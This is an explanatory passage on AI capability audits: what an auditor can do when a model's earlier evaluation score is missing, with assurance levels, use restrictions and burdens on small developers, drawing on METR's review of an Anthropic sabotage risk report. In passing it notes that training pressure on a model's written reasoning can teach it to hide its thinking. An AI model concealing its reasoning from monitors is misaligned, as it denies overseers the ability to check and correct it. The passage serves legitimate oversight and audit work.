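The auditor should first ask in writing, with specific questions, why the score is missing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a useful example. Anthropic had argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed little risk of sabotage. METR listed the assumptions its review depended on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one or explain why it couldn't. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get results close to the best Anthropic had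 seen. For a missing June score, the auditor could ask whether anybody tested the model, even informally, whether the weights still exist, and who decided not to run the test.

Next, the auditor should look for records that support the answers. METR asked Anthropic for more detail in five areas, including its initial claim that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In response, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

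METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It interviewed only one before publishing, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, and METR disclosed the number so that readers could judge it. It also said that it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective computing power.

If the records contain no June score, the auditor can calculate bounds on the jump or use a proxy baseline. In the example, the jump could be anywhere from 0 to 42 points, so the auditor can't tell whether it would trigger the 15-point gain alarm. The auditor should then rate how much the missing score matters. METR calls an issue minor if it is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant if it adds real uncertainty without changing that conclusion, and critical if it probably would change it.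 If the bounds had shown a gain of at most 12 points, the missing score would be a minor issue for the gain alarm. Here it is at least significant, and it is critical if the company's safety case depends on no jump having occurred.

The auditor should state the assumption next to the conclusion in the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings have explicit conditions and lapse automatically when an important condition no longer holds. In the example, the auditor could write that nobody tested the June model, that its score was probably between 20 and 62, and that the audit therefore can't rule out a gain above 15 points. If the auditor clears the company using a proxy baseline, the finding should lapse when somebody shows that the proxy was off by more than the stated margin.

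An auditor may believe that a model's capabilities haven't jumped and still report that the company hasn't shown this. METR made this distinction between agreeing with a company's conclusion and accepting its evidence in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report.

### Lowering the level of assurance

Readers also need to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, from limited to very high, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. A higher level doesn't mean the company is safer, since an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are poor. The last column of the table applies the levels to the missing June score.

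| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can do about the June score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Usually weeks; prompts to several model versions and a few internal documents | Ask, and report the answer as the company's own statement |
| 2, moderate | Months; samples of testing logs, records of computing power, interviews across the company | Look for traces of a test and repeat some of the company's evaluations |
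| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, with authority to examine any concern | Search all the records and rerun any model that still exists |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Look for evidence that the company deliberately hid or destroyed a score |

At the first level, auditors take most of a company's statements at face value. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor concluding that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion is about the level of an ability at one time, so an auditor with the same access and no baseline should not claim that the ability hasn't grown.

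Second-level audits can detect cherry-picked results and sloppy practice, but they are less likely to detect deliberate deception. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, only the first level was achievable, and they expected the second by the middle of the year. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if companies and others invested heavily.

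A missing baseline needn't lower the assurance level of the whole audit. For example, the auditor may have moderate assurance that the current model can't build a biological weapon, but only limited assurance that its hacking ability didn't jump after June. If the auditor gives a level for each claim, readers can see which conclusions to rely on. A single level for the whole audit would either hide the gap or make the well-supported findings look weak.

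### Restricting use

If the gap still matters, the last stage is to restrict what the developer can do with the model. An auditor usually can't order this but can recommend it to the company's board, a regulator or a large customer. The company in the example could apply the safeguards for a gain above 15 points, keep the model away from its most sensitive work, and delay using it to build the next model. The restrictions would end if a retest of a June snapshot found a smaller gain.

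Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that regulators should halt AI development if evaluations reveal unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify the assumptions behind those evaluations. Like a default rule, this requires the developer to show that its evidence is good enough. They see no current way to justify some of those assumptions for models that might cause harm on their own, so a strict version of their rule could halt work on advanced models even at companies that had tested diligently.

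If only one baseline is missing, temporarily restricting that model is usually a better first step than a halt. A halt makes more sense if the possible jump would make the model catastrophically dangerous, or if the company repeatedly skips tests it could have run. Inspectors can also respond to repeated gaps with more frequent surprise tests.

### Small and honest developers

A default rule is harder on small developers, because a test may cost a start-up as much as it costs a large company, while a delay costs the start-up less. In the earlier example, the test cost $0.5 million and crossing the threshold cost $10 million, so only a developer that put the chance of crossing above 95% had a reason to refuse. If crossing would cost a small company only $0.6 million, it has a reason to refuse once it puts that chance above 17%. If crossing costs less than the test, the company saves money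 by refusing even when it is certain that its model is harmless, so its refusal is almost no evidence of danger.

Paperwork can also drive small firms out of a market. *Regulating Product Communication* cites a 2005 study by Bushee and Leuz, who found that the cost of disclosure rules had forced smaller firms to leave a market for shares traded outside the main exchanges. An AI rule with the same effect would drive out small developers, including some that had never built a dangerous model, and leave the largest developers with fewer competitors.

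Regulators can reduce the burden by paying for a basic test or running it themselves. A small developer could also rebut the presumption with cheaper evidence. For example, it should count in the developer's favour if no known model trained with similar computing power has come near the threshold, unless the developer started from someone else's more capable model. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend limited assurance for frontier AI in general and moderate assurance for the companies closest to the state of the art.

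An honest large developer may also lose a score through a technical fault or find that the right test didn't exist in June. It should get a short period to test a stored snapshot of the model before the default takes effect. If it reported the fault at the time and kept the snapshot, the auditor can run the missing test at the developer's expense and lift any restriction. A developer that deleted the snapshot after the rule took effect has a weaker claim to leniency, because storing the file would have cost little.
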